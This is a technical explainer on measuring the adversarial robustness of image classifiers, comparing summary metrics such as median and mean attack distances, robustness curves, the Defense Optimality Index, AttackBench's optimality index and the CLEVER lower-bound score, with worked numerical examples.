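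The total **area under the robustness curve** equals the mean distance. Each of the n inputs adds a strip of height 1/n whose width is that input's distance, so the area is the sum of the distances divided by n. If we measure the area only up to some radius L, every distance above L counts as L. Failures also count as L, so the area stays finite.

| Summary | Input already misclassified | Attack failed |
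|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | Infinite; harmless below half the inputs |
| Mean | 0 | Infinite, unless left out or given a finite value |
| *DeepFool*'s average | Distance to a change in the predicted class | No rule; the toolbox leaves it out |
| Area under the curve up to L | 0 | L |

Cinà and colleagues caution against comparing areas between networks whose accuracy on unaltered inputs differs. Suppose one network classifies 90% of inputs correctly, each with a minimal adversarial distance of 1, and another classifies 60% correctly, each with a distance of 1.5. Both areas are 0.9. Errors on unaltered inputs arguably should lower a score used to rank networks, but the area doesn't show how much of it comes from accuracy and how much from distance.

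### Two networks with the same median

Consider two networks tested on the same five inputs. Network A has distances 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Network B has 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 3.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean distance | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 1.0 | 0% | 40% |

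The networks are equally robust by the median, but an attacker who can make changes of up to 0.3 succeeds on none of A's inputs and two of B's. With changes of up to 1.0, the attacker succeeds on all of A's inputs and only three of B's. The median gives only one point on the curve. A third network with distances 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same median, even though it gets two of the five inputs wrong without any attack.

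By the mean, B is more than twice as robust as A, but two inputs account for 88% of B's total distance, and two others still fail at a distance of 0.1 or less. If B's largest distance were 30 instead of 3, its mean would rise to 6.53, but its robust accuracy would stay the same at every radius below 3.

Real curves can also fall steeply, which a median doesn't show. The best-known adversarially trained MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 88.0% at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 in the best evaluation that Pintor and colleagues cite. In their own tests on 1,000 images, the smallest median distance that any attack found for this network was 0.330. Robust accuracy therefore falls from 88% to about 50% when the radius grows by a tenth. A gentle decline starting at radius zero could give the same median.

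### What happens when researchers optimise a mean

Research on randomised smoothing shows what can happen when a field adopts a mean as its target. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Researchers use the share of copies that agree to calculate a radius within which the answer provably stays the same, with high confidence. They often report the average radius over a test set. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the formula, which counts misclassified inputs as 0. These radii are lower bounds, unlike the distances that attacks find, but averaging them raises similar problems.

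Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius. Because noise never changes its answer, the radius provable for the inputs it happens to get right grows without limit as more noisy copies are tested. In their example, two classes are equally common, and a second classifier gets 90% of the noisy copies of every input right. With 100 copies per input, the second classifier has an average radius of 0.756, slightly above the constant classifier's 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for all larger numbers of copies.

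Attack distances have the same weakness. No attack can succeed on an input that a constant classifier gets right, so the classifier's mean distance is infinite. If more than half the test inputs belong to the class it always predicts, its median distance is infinite too. The problem would be visible in the robustness curve, which would be a flat line at the share of test inputs in that class.

Sun and colleagues also found the problem in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared four newer training methods with the simplest one, which adds noise to the training images. At one noise level, the newer methods raised the average radius from 0.56 to between 0.68 and 0.76. But they did so by improving results on inputs that were already easy, and they did worse than the simple method on hard ones. To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues changed the simple method to drop hard images during training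 and concentrate on easy ones. This gave the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. They also looked at ten earlier papers that had customised their networks and claimed the best results. Seven had based the claim on the average radius without improving results at every radius.

Part of this bias is specific to randomised smoothing. Raising the share of agreeing copies from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 76%, so easy inputs offer unusually large gains. The mean of ordinary distances doesn't magnify gains on easy inputs in this way, but it counts an extra 0.1 on an input that is already safe up to 3 the same as an extra 0.1 on an input that fails at 0.05. A designer can therefore still raise the mean without helping the most vulnerable inputs.

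A mean distance also depends on which inputs are tested. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) showed that distances vary with how difficult and how typical the inputs are, and proposed a score that corrects for this using the network's loss on each input. For logistic regression with two classes, the paper proves that the corrected score doesn't depend on the choice of inputs, but for neural networks it offers only experimental evidence. If two networks are tested on different images, their means may differ because one set was easier, which is a reason to compare networks on the same inputs.

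### One radius or the whole curve

Robust accuracy at one fixed radius needs no special convention for misclassified inputs, which count as errors, or for inputs on which the attack failed, which count as correct. Counting failed attacks as correct may overstate the network's robustness, but nobody has to decide what to do with an infinite distance.

A fixed radius can also match a stated threat, and it produces a claim that others can test. For example, an attack by Pintor and colleagues lowered one CIFAR-10 network's claimed accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 67.9% to 65.5%. A fixed radius also makes networks easy to compare. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by running AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on all of them at the same radius.

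A third advantage is that a sensibly chosen radius excludes changes that are too large to matter. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled *DeepFool*'s changes to MNIST digits, some could turn one digit into another. The mean and the full area are higher for a network that keeps its original answer even after such changes, and the largest distances contribute the most.

The whole curve loses much less information than a single number. It shows A's sudden collapse, B's vulnerable inputs and the constant classifier's flat line. Anyone with a particular threat in mind can read off the accuracy at the relevant radius. Risse and colleagues argue for curves, but they accept that one still needs some idea of which changes are small and which are large, especially when curves cross, and that what counts as small or large depends on the data.

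Cutting the area off at a maximum radius brings back the choice that the area was supposed to avoid. If we cap all distances at 0.6, A's mean is 0.5 and B's is 0.37. If we cap them at 1.0, A's mean is still 0.5, but B's is 0.53. The order changes at a cap of 0.925, and the two lists of distances give us no basis for choosing a cap above or below that value.

### Crossing curves among 30 defended networks

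Scionis and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for published defences, using 20 networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. For each network and norm, they ran a combination of minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images and drew the curve.

Some of the curves cross beyond the usual radius. At the standard l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained against l-infinity changes kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together kept 58.9%. The second network is ahead at larger radii. In l-infinity, the only such pair observed was on ImageNet, where the leader at 4/255 had 53.9% accuracy and the other network had 45.2%.

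Rankings by AutoAttack accuracy at ten radii were unstable on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Only one l-infinity pair crossed beyond the standard radius, so most of the ImageNet moves must have happened at smaller radii.

But changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness. At the l2 radius of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, a difference of only 16 images out of 1,000. A network could overtake all five by classifying a few more images correctly. The crossing pair is stronger evidence than the count of 17, because its 12-point lead is too large to be a near-tie.

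### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It compares each network with an imaginary one that does as well on every input as the best network in the pool. Let d(x; f) be the smallest distance that the attacks found for input x on network f. The imaginary network's distance, and the index, are

d*(x) = max over all f in the pool of d(x; f),

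DOI(f) = (area under f's robustness curve) / (area under the curve of d*).

Both areas are measured from radius zero to the radius where the imaginary network's curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the defense frontier, reaches zero. The frontier reaches zero only if the attacks eventually succeed on every input for every network. The index lies between 0 and 100%, and a network gets 100% only if its curve matches the frontier.

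No network's distance can exceed d*(x), so the upper limit never cuts anything off, and each area is simply a mean distance. The number of inputs cancels, which leaves

DOI(f) = Σ d(x; f) / Σ d*(x).

Because the denominator is the same for every network in the pool, ranking networks by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. The calculation below is for networks A and B, with their distances matched in the order listed above.

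| Input | A | B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 5.65 | 6.35 |
| DOI | 39% | 89% | |

Adding a network D with distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 10 to the pool raises the sum of the largest distances to 13.35. A's index falls to 19% and B's to 42%, although neither network has changed. D ranks first with 78%, even though an attacker can fool it on four of the five inputs with a change of just 0.1.

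The level of the index depends on the pool, so scores from different pools aren't comparable, and a score of 80% doesn't mean 80% of what is achievable in principle. In the example, the order of A and B doesn't depend on the pool, because adding D divides both scores by the same amount. The ranking does depend on using the mean, which is why D wins. Scionis and colleagues deal with the dependence on the pool by publishing a fixed reference set of networks. They also acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a network is more robust to small changes or to large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

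The crossing CIFAR-10 pair shows the effect on real networks. The network that trails by 12 points at the standard l2 radius has an index of 60.4%, slightly above the leader's 59.5%. The leader is still the better choice for someone worried about changes of up to 0.5, despite its lower index.

The index also depends on how many queries the attacks are allowed. In l0, one network's score rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when Scionis and colleagues increased the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 per image. More queries can only shorten the measured distances, and the score rose because the distances on the frontier shrank by a larger proportion than the network's own. Another network's score fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and it dropped one place in the ranking. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same at all three query budgets they tried.

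### Why one norm can't stand in for the others

The index doesn't require choosing a radius, but it still requires choosing a norm, and the CIFAR-10 rankings differ a lot between norms. The table gives the rank out of 20 for five of the networks, with the index in brackets.

| Adversarial training against | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 (72.2%) | 18 (17.3%) | 18 (19.9%) | 18 (13.5%) |
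| l1 | 3 (63.4%) | 1 (81.9%) | 3 (73.9%) | 16 (43.3%) |
| l2 | 5 (50.1%) | 2 (64.1%) | 1 (82.0%) | 12 (54.5%) |
| l-infinity | 13 (36.0%) | 14 (25.5%) | 16 (54.2%) | 1 (87.7%) |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 2 (64.6%) | 3 (60.0%) | 7 (60.4%) | 15 (45.6%) |

In each norm, the top network was adversarially trained against that norm. The networks trained against l1 and l2 also do well in each other's norm and in l0, but not in l-infinity. The network trained against three norms at once came only 15th in l-infinity, so it wasn't strong in all three.

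The ImageNet rankings agree much better across norms. The same five networks fill the top half in l0, l1 and l2, and four of them are also in the top half in l-infinity. All ten ImageNet networks had adversarial training against l-infinity, which probably explains some of the agreement. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 12 CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity training still change order. The best of them in l-infinity is only eighth among the 12 in l1, although the l1 scores differ little, with 11 of the 12 between 22% and 32%.

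Two robustness curves can also cross in one norm and not in another, even when both classifiers are linear. Changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve, but it can stretch two curves by different amounts, and Risse and colleagues gave an example where this changes whether they cross. They also compared two CIFAR-10 networks at radii typical of the literature and found that one was more robust at 2/255 in l-infinity and the other at 0.1 in l2.

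## How far above the true minimum can an attack's distance be?

An attack can overestimate the minimal distance so much that switching attacks reverses which network looks more robust. Croce and Hein ran several l2 attacks on three MNIST networks and reported these mean distances.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially trained against l-infinity changes | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
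| Adversarially trained against l2 changes | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |

The l-infinity-trained network appears to be the most robust of the three in l2 when measured with DeepFool, but half as robust as the l2-trained network and barely more robust than the undefended one when measured with FAB. FAB found adversarial examples for the l-infinity-trained network at a mean distance of 1.12, so the true mean cannot be DeepFool's 4.95. FAB's mean of 2.24 for the l2-trained network is also only an upper bound, but it is probably close to the minimum, because Carlini-Wagner came within 5% of it and a fourth attack within 1%.

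Overestimated distances can still rank networks correctly if the overestimate is proportionally similar for each network. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's mean l2 distances were about 30% above FAB's on all three networks that Croce and Hein tested, so both attacks ranked them in the same order. The excess varied more on MNIST, where DeepFool's distance was 13% above FAB's on the undefended network, 38% above on the l2-trained one, and more than four times FAB's on the l-infinity-trained one.

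The Carlini-Wagner column ranks the networks correctly only because its means leave out failed attacks. At an l2 radius of 3, Carlini-Wagner left the l-infinity-trained network with 46.8% robust accuracy and the l2-trained one with 17.2%. FAB, with 100 starting points, left them with 0% and 11.0%. If Carlini-Wagner had succeeded on every image, its robust accuracies on the l-infinity-trained network would imply a mean distance of at least 2.1, but the mean in the column is 1.76. Its median distance, which does count failures, is between 2.5 and 3 for that network and between 2 and 2.5 for the l2-trained one. A researcher who reported this attack's medians would therefore also have ranked the networks in the wrong order.

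### How gradient masking produces such gaps

One kind of masking comes from the scale of a network's scores. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is computed after the softmax. With two classes and a margin g, this gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by

−1 / (1 + e^g).

At a margin of 10, the factor's size is about 1/22,000. Multiplying all the scores by 20 raises the margin to 200 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The network's predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but the attack has no direction to follow.

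Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, claiming 31.4% robust accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 90.2% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss. When Croce and Hein divided its scores by a million, accuracy under the same attack fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB, which isn't affected by the scale of the scores, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

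Croce and Hein also attribute FAB's success on the l-infinity-trained MNIST network to its using only the gradient's direction. That can't explain why DeepFool did so badly, since multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change DeepFool's result either. The gradient can also mislead an attack when the margin falls much more slowly near the input than near the boundary. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance up to a distance of 1, then by 9 per unit, so that it reaches zero at 1.1. DeepFool extrapolates the initial slope and jumps to a distance of 10. The class has already changed there, so DeepFool stops and returns 10.2 after the overshoot. The fast minimum-norm attack, starting with steps of length 1, crosses the boundary at about 2 and then shrinks its radius until it gets close to 1.1.

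The experiments don't show whether this happened on MNIST, but they suggest that gradients near the original images did little to help the attack find the closest adversarial examples. At an l2 radius of 1.5, the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy under FAB was 47.0% with one starting point, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with a hundred. Going from one starting point to a hundred lowered the l2-trained network's accuracy only from 83.8% to 83.6%. A large drop in accuracy after restarts is therefore a sign that the distances from a single run are too high.

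Running the same attack for longer may not bring its distance closer to the minimum. Croce and Hein ran Carlini-Wagner with 40 values of its constant c and up to 10,000 steps for each. This took 944 seconds on 1,000 MNIST images, while FAB with ten starting points took 161. At a radius of 2, the l-infinity-trained network still had 64.4% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 1.8% against FAB.

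*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) notes that many defences seemed robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail, and that more rigorous evaluations later broke them.

FAB isn't always the strongest attack either. On the same l-infinity-trained network, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.325, FAB left 81.3% accuracy after 100 starts, while a fixed-radius attack left 64.2% after 50. FAB therefore overstated the network's l-infinity robustness by at least 17 percentage points, even though it had exposed the network's weakness in l2.

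### Comparing attacks on equal terms

If no attack is best everywhere, researchers need to know which ones usually come closest to the minimum. Papers that introduce new attacks are a poor guide, because their comparisons with earlier attacks differ in the networks, code and amount of computation they use. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that holds these conditions fixed.

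AttackBench gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 queries per input. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so an attack that makes one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. AttackBench limits queries rather than steps because a step limit would favour attacks that make extra passes within each step. A wrapper around the network counts the queries, so the attack's code doesn't need to change. When an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops further progress without causing a crash. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example found during the run, since some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was closer.

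Fixed-radius attacks have to split the 2,000 queries among ten runs. The benchmark doubles the radius after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one radius that fails and one that succeeds, then uses the remaining runs for a binary search between them.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original code. They used nine networks. Five were for CIFAR-10, including one undefended network and one whose defence obscures its gradients. Four were for ImageNet, and three of these were adversarially trained. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, but ran only 35 implementations on ImageNet to save computation.

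### The attack frontier and the optimality index

To judge an attack's distances, one would ideally compare them with the true minimal distances. These are unknown for networks of this size, so AttackBench uses the attack frontier instead. For each input, the frontier is the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. The optimality index then measures how close one attack comes to the frontier on one network:

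index(a) = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area(a)) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area of the frontier).

Here ρ(0) is the network's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and ε₀ is the smallest radius at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. Each area is the area under a robustness curve from radius 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds below ε₀ leaves an area of ρ(0)·ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every input scores 100%. (The formula in *AttackBench* prints ρ(ε₀) for ρ(0), but the text makes clear that accuracy on unaltered inputs is meant, and Scionis and colleagues print it that way.)

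Suppose two attacks make up the whole pool and a network gets one of five inputs wrong to begin with.

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | failed | 2 | 2 |
| Area up to radius 2 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Index | 80% | 87% | 100% |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 2, so ρ(0)·ε₀ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Attack 1 scores (1.6 − 1.12)/(1.6 − 1.00) = 80%. Its distance of 3 on input 4 counts as 2, the same as a failure.

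One unusually robust input can nearly eliminate the effect of moderate overestimates on the index, so a high index doesn't guarantee that every distance is close to minimal. For example, if we add a sixth input on which both attacks find a distance of 10, ε₀ rises from 2 to 10. Attack 2's index rises to 99%, although its distance on input 3 is still 40% too large. Attack 1's index drops to 73%, because its failure on input 5 now counts as a distance of 10.

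For each dataset, AttackBench ranks attacks by their average index over the networks. On CIFAR-10, the highest averages were 98.4% in l0 (σ-zero), 93.2% in l1 (PDPGD, a proximal-gradient attack), 92.9% in l2 (DDN) and 97.6% in l-infinity (a version of APGD aimed at specific wrong classes). No attack reached 100%, so even the top-ranked attacks missed closer adversarial examples that others had found. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, as the fast minimum-norm attack does, and all of them vary the step size during the run.

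DeepFool did far worse. The version in the Foolbox library scored 40.6% in l2, even though it eventually fooled the network on 98.6% of inputs. It used only about 510 of its 2,000 queries because it stops at its first success. A high success rate at unlimited distance therefore doesn't mean that the distances are close to minimal.

### The same attack from different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts at each radius, which is five in the toolbox and one in the original. The extra starts use up the query limit before the search can reach small radii.

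The default setting doesn't suit the query budget, which is a milder problem than a mistake in the algorithm. Given enough queries at one fixed radius, five starting points would normally do at least as well as one. But someone who ran the toolbox's version with its default settings and 2,000 queries would have reported distances that were much too large.

A reimplementation of an attack sometimes outperforms the original code. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l-infinity, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's output scores.

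Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner waste queries by computing the gradients of two scores in separate backward passes when one pass would do. Foolbox's l0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack crashed with an indexing error during projection, and the version of DeepFool in another library, TorchAttacks, crashed on batches that contained certain labels. A poor default is harder to notice than a crash because it returns plausible distances, and you can't tell from a single result that another version would have found smaller ones.

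### Building an ensemble from the frontier

Running the whole pool of attacks would give the smallest distances, since the frontier combines the best results of many attacks, but it would take a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller ensembles that come close to the frontier. For each input, they used the smallest distance that any attack in the ensemble found, and they measured the ensemble's optimality index against the frontier of their own pool.

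The greedy procedure mentioned earlier starts with no queries allotted to any attack. At each round, it considers raising the allowance of every attack to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000 per run, and computes

gain = increase in the average index / number of added queries.

It then makes the change with the largest gain per query. For example, it prefers 100 queries that raise the index by 0.3 percentage points to 500 queries that raise it by 1 point, because the gains per 100 queries are 0.3 and 0.2 points. The procedure stops when the total reaches the limit or no change helps. Because it is greedy, it may miss the best allocation.

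The pool includes each attack and variations on it. Runs can target any of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and most attacks can restart from five random points. A run that targets one class still counts as successful if it reaches a different wrong class.

The procedure produced ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so a user can start small and continue the same runs later. Much of the larger budgets went to variations rather than longer runs. In the l1 ensemble, random restarts account for 9,300 of the 12,000 queries.

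Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others to check that the allocations weren't specific to the networks used to choose them. The average index never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. On the 13 held-out networks, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average from 97.8% to 98.9% in l1, from 98.8% to 99.6% in l2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% in l-infinity.

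### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks, using the optimality index, which covers the whole curve, and robust accuracy at the reference radius for each norm. The results below are for the 12,000-query ensembles. A negative number in the last column means the ensemble found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

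| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | At least as strong at the reference radius | Mean difference in robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ensembles' advantage is clearest in l2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy at a radius of 3 and the ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the network's robust accuracy by almost a third. In l-infinity, AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the reference radius. The ensemble ties with it on four of five networks and leaves 0.9 points more accuracy on the fifth.

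The comparison of whole curves favours the ensembles in two ways. First, Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations to maximise the index and built the frontier from the same pool of attacks. Second, AutoAttack doesn't return minimal distances, so they ran it at ten radii per network and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve lies below them. In l-infinity, most of the differences are also small, below 0.3 percentage points of the index.

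AutoAttack has the advantage at the reference radius because it uses all its queries there. It also often needs fewer queries, because it stops on an input once it has fooled the network. On the held-out networks it averaged at most 3,682 queries per input in l1, about 7,000 in l2 and 6,700 in l-infinity. With 4,000 queries, the l1 ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the reference radius on only 2 of the 13 networks. In l2, 4,000 queries were enough for the ensemble to match or beat AutoAttack at that radius on all 13. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a single l-infinity radius, while the ensembles provide a curve from one set of runs and a stronger test in l2.

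### What more search can settle

More queries can only shorten the measured distances, so they can only lower the robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Suppose a laboratory has tested an established defence with 12,000 queries per input and wants to know whether a new one improves on it. It can first test the new defence on the same inputs with 4,000 queries each. If the new curve is already below the old one everywhere, the other 8,000 queries can't raise it, and the laboratory can reject the new defence after a third of the queries.

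In one l-infinity example on CIFAR-10, the 4,000-query curve of a network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together was already below the 12,000-query curve of the best l-infinity-trained network. If the curves had been close or had crossed, the same runs could have been resumed up to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

The early rejection shows that the new defence can't beat the established one's *measured* curve. Scionis and colleagues also conclude that their rejected network is less robust at every size of change. That is very plausible for these two networks, which are far apart, but upper bounds alone can't prove it. The same inference would fail for the MNIST networks. DeepFool gives a mean distance of 3.10 for the l2-trained network and 4.95 for the l-infinity-trained one, and further search could only reduce the 3.10. A laboratory that rejected the l2-trained network for that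 reason would have kept the network that FAB can fool with changes half as large.

Rejecting a network for missing a fixed requirement doesn't have this weakness. If a network must keep 60% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on a given test set and an attack brings it down to 55%, it has failed, and no later result can reverse that. If the attack leaves it at 65%, another attack might still bring it below 60%, however many queries the first one used.

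### When every attack in the pool fails together

The attack frontier makes up for one attack's failure if another attack succeeds, but not if they all fail for the same reason. In the earlier example with a switched-off ReLU, every attack that follows gradients from the original input ends at a distance of about 2, although the minimum is about 0.60. If the pool contained only such attacks, the frontier would also be about 2, and each attack would appear close to optimal.

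Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool doesn't faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients or include steps with no gradient, because it contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the network. AutoAttack has an advantage on these defences because one of its four attacks, Square, uses only the network's outputs. A comparison on other kinds of defences won't show this advantage.

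The same caution applies to the network with obscured gradients in *AttackBench*. On that network, σ-zero scored 96.7% in l0 and the fast minimum-norm attack scored 92.8%. Both attacks therefore came close to the best result in a pool that also relied on gradients, but the scores don't measure how far that best result was from the true minimum. Attacks that use only the network's outputs could easily be added to such pools, since the frontier is computed only from the attacks' distances. Even then, measuring how far the frontier lies above the minimum would require an exact method or a certified lower bound.

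## Why was a score without attacks proposed, and how does CLEVER compute it?

A distance found by an attack depends on the attack as well as on the network. Weng and colleagues wanted a measure that depends only on the network, so in 2018 they proposed the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). CLEVER uses the network's gradients at random points around the input to estimate a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance, without running an attack.

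Weng and colleagues argued that designing attacks and measuring robustness are separate tasks, and that a measure of robustness shouldn't depend on which attacks happen to exist. Researchers had been measuring robustness by the success rates and distances of particular attacks. Adversarial training makes the problem worse, because a network trained on one attack's examples may resist that attack and still be vulnerable to others, so testing it with the same attack overstates its robustness. They followed the example of scores such as BLEU, which rates a machine translation without regard to how the system produced it.

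Exact verification also avoids attacks, but it worked only for very small networks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that verifying a network of a few hundred neurons on a single input could take hours, and that even useful lower bounds existed only for MNIST and CIFAR networks. ImageNet networks, which take 150,528 numbers as input compared with 784 for MNIST, were too large for either method.

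CLEVER combines two older ideas. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function changes within a given ball around an input, to derive a lower bound on that input's minimal adversarial distance. The paper presented its bounds as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, but it gave a formula for the constant only for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function. *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (Wood and Zhang, 1996) had estimated such constants for functions of one variable, using sampling and extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

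### How fast can the margin fall?

If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than the margin divided by L can alter the decision. The proof takes three steps. Let g be the margin over one rival class, x the input and δ a change of size at most R.

1. By the mean value theorem, the straight line from x to x + δ contains a point z whose gradient accounts for the whole change in the margin: g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(z) · δ.
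2. By Hölder's inequality, the last term can't be lower than −‖∇g(z)‖q ‖δ‖p, where q is the dual of p.
3. The point z lies in the ball of radius R around x, so its gradient norm is at most L, the largest gradient norm anywhere in that ball.

Together these give

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖p.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖p is below g(x)/L. In one dimension, it is a straight line that starts at g(x) and slopes down at rate L. The true margin never falls below that line, so it can't reach zero before the line does.

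Each rival class j has its own margin gⱼ and its own constant Lⱼ. The decision is safe only if no rival overtakes the predicted class, which gives the full bound:

minimal distance ≥ min( g₁(x)/L₁, g₂(x)/L₂, …, R ).

CLEVER's name includes "cross" because each of these constants belongs to the difference between two classes' scores rather than to a single score. Multiplying all the scores by 20 multiplies every margin and every constant by 20, so the bound stays the same. The proof works only for true norms, so it doesn't cover l0.

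For a linear classifier the bound is exact, because the gradient is the same everywhere. When the margin is curved, the bound is usually too low, because it is calculated as if the margin fell all the way to zero at the fastest rate found anywhere in the ball. The steepest point may be on the far side of the input from the decision boundary, or the margin there may fall fastest in a direction that doesn't lead to the boundary.

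### What the radius does

The cap at R is there because L covers only the gradients inside the ball. The earlier margin with a single ReLU unit shows what goes wrong without it:

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 10·max(0, x₂ − 0.5).

Within a ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 0), the unit is off and the gradient has length 0.5, so the margin divided by L is 1/0.5 = 2. This is larger than the true minimal distance of 0.60, because the unit switches on just outside the ball. Capping the bound at the ball's radius gives 0.5, which is a correct lower bound.

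A small radius therefore limits the bound directly, while a large one includes steeper gradients and raises L. The elliptical margin used earlier to illustrate DeepFool, x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, shows both effects. At the point (1, 1), the margin is 1 and the true l2 distance is 0.129.

| Radius R | Largest gradient norm in the ball | Margin divided by it | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.64 | 0.116 | 0.050 |
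| 0.11 | 9.10 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 0.2 | 9.81 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All four bounds are valid, but the one from the largest ball is only a sixth of the true distance. If we could compute L exactly, we could try many radii and keep the best bound.

Weng and colleagues used R = 5 throughout their experiments. Their l2 scores for CIFAR-10 networks averaged below 0.22 when any wrong class counted, so the ball's radius was more than 20 times these averages. In l-infinity, a cap of 5 can never matter, because images with pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

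### Networks with ReLUs

Hein and Andriushchenko's proof assumes that the gradient exists everywhere. In a ReLU network it doesn't, because the slope of each unit changes abruptly where its input is zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks, which include most image classifiers.

Weng and colleagues extended the bound by cutting the line from x to x + δ at its kinks. They argue that the line crosses only finitely many kinks because a network has finitely many units. Between two neighbouring kinks the margin is smooth, so by the original argument it can fall by at most L times the length of that piece. Adding up the pieces limits the total fall to L times the length of the whole line, as before. The only change is that L is now the largest one-sided slope in any direction at any point of the ball.

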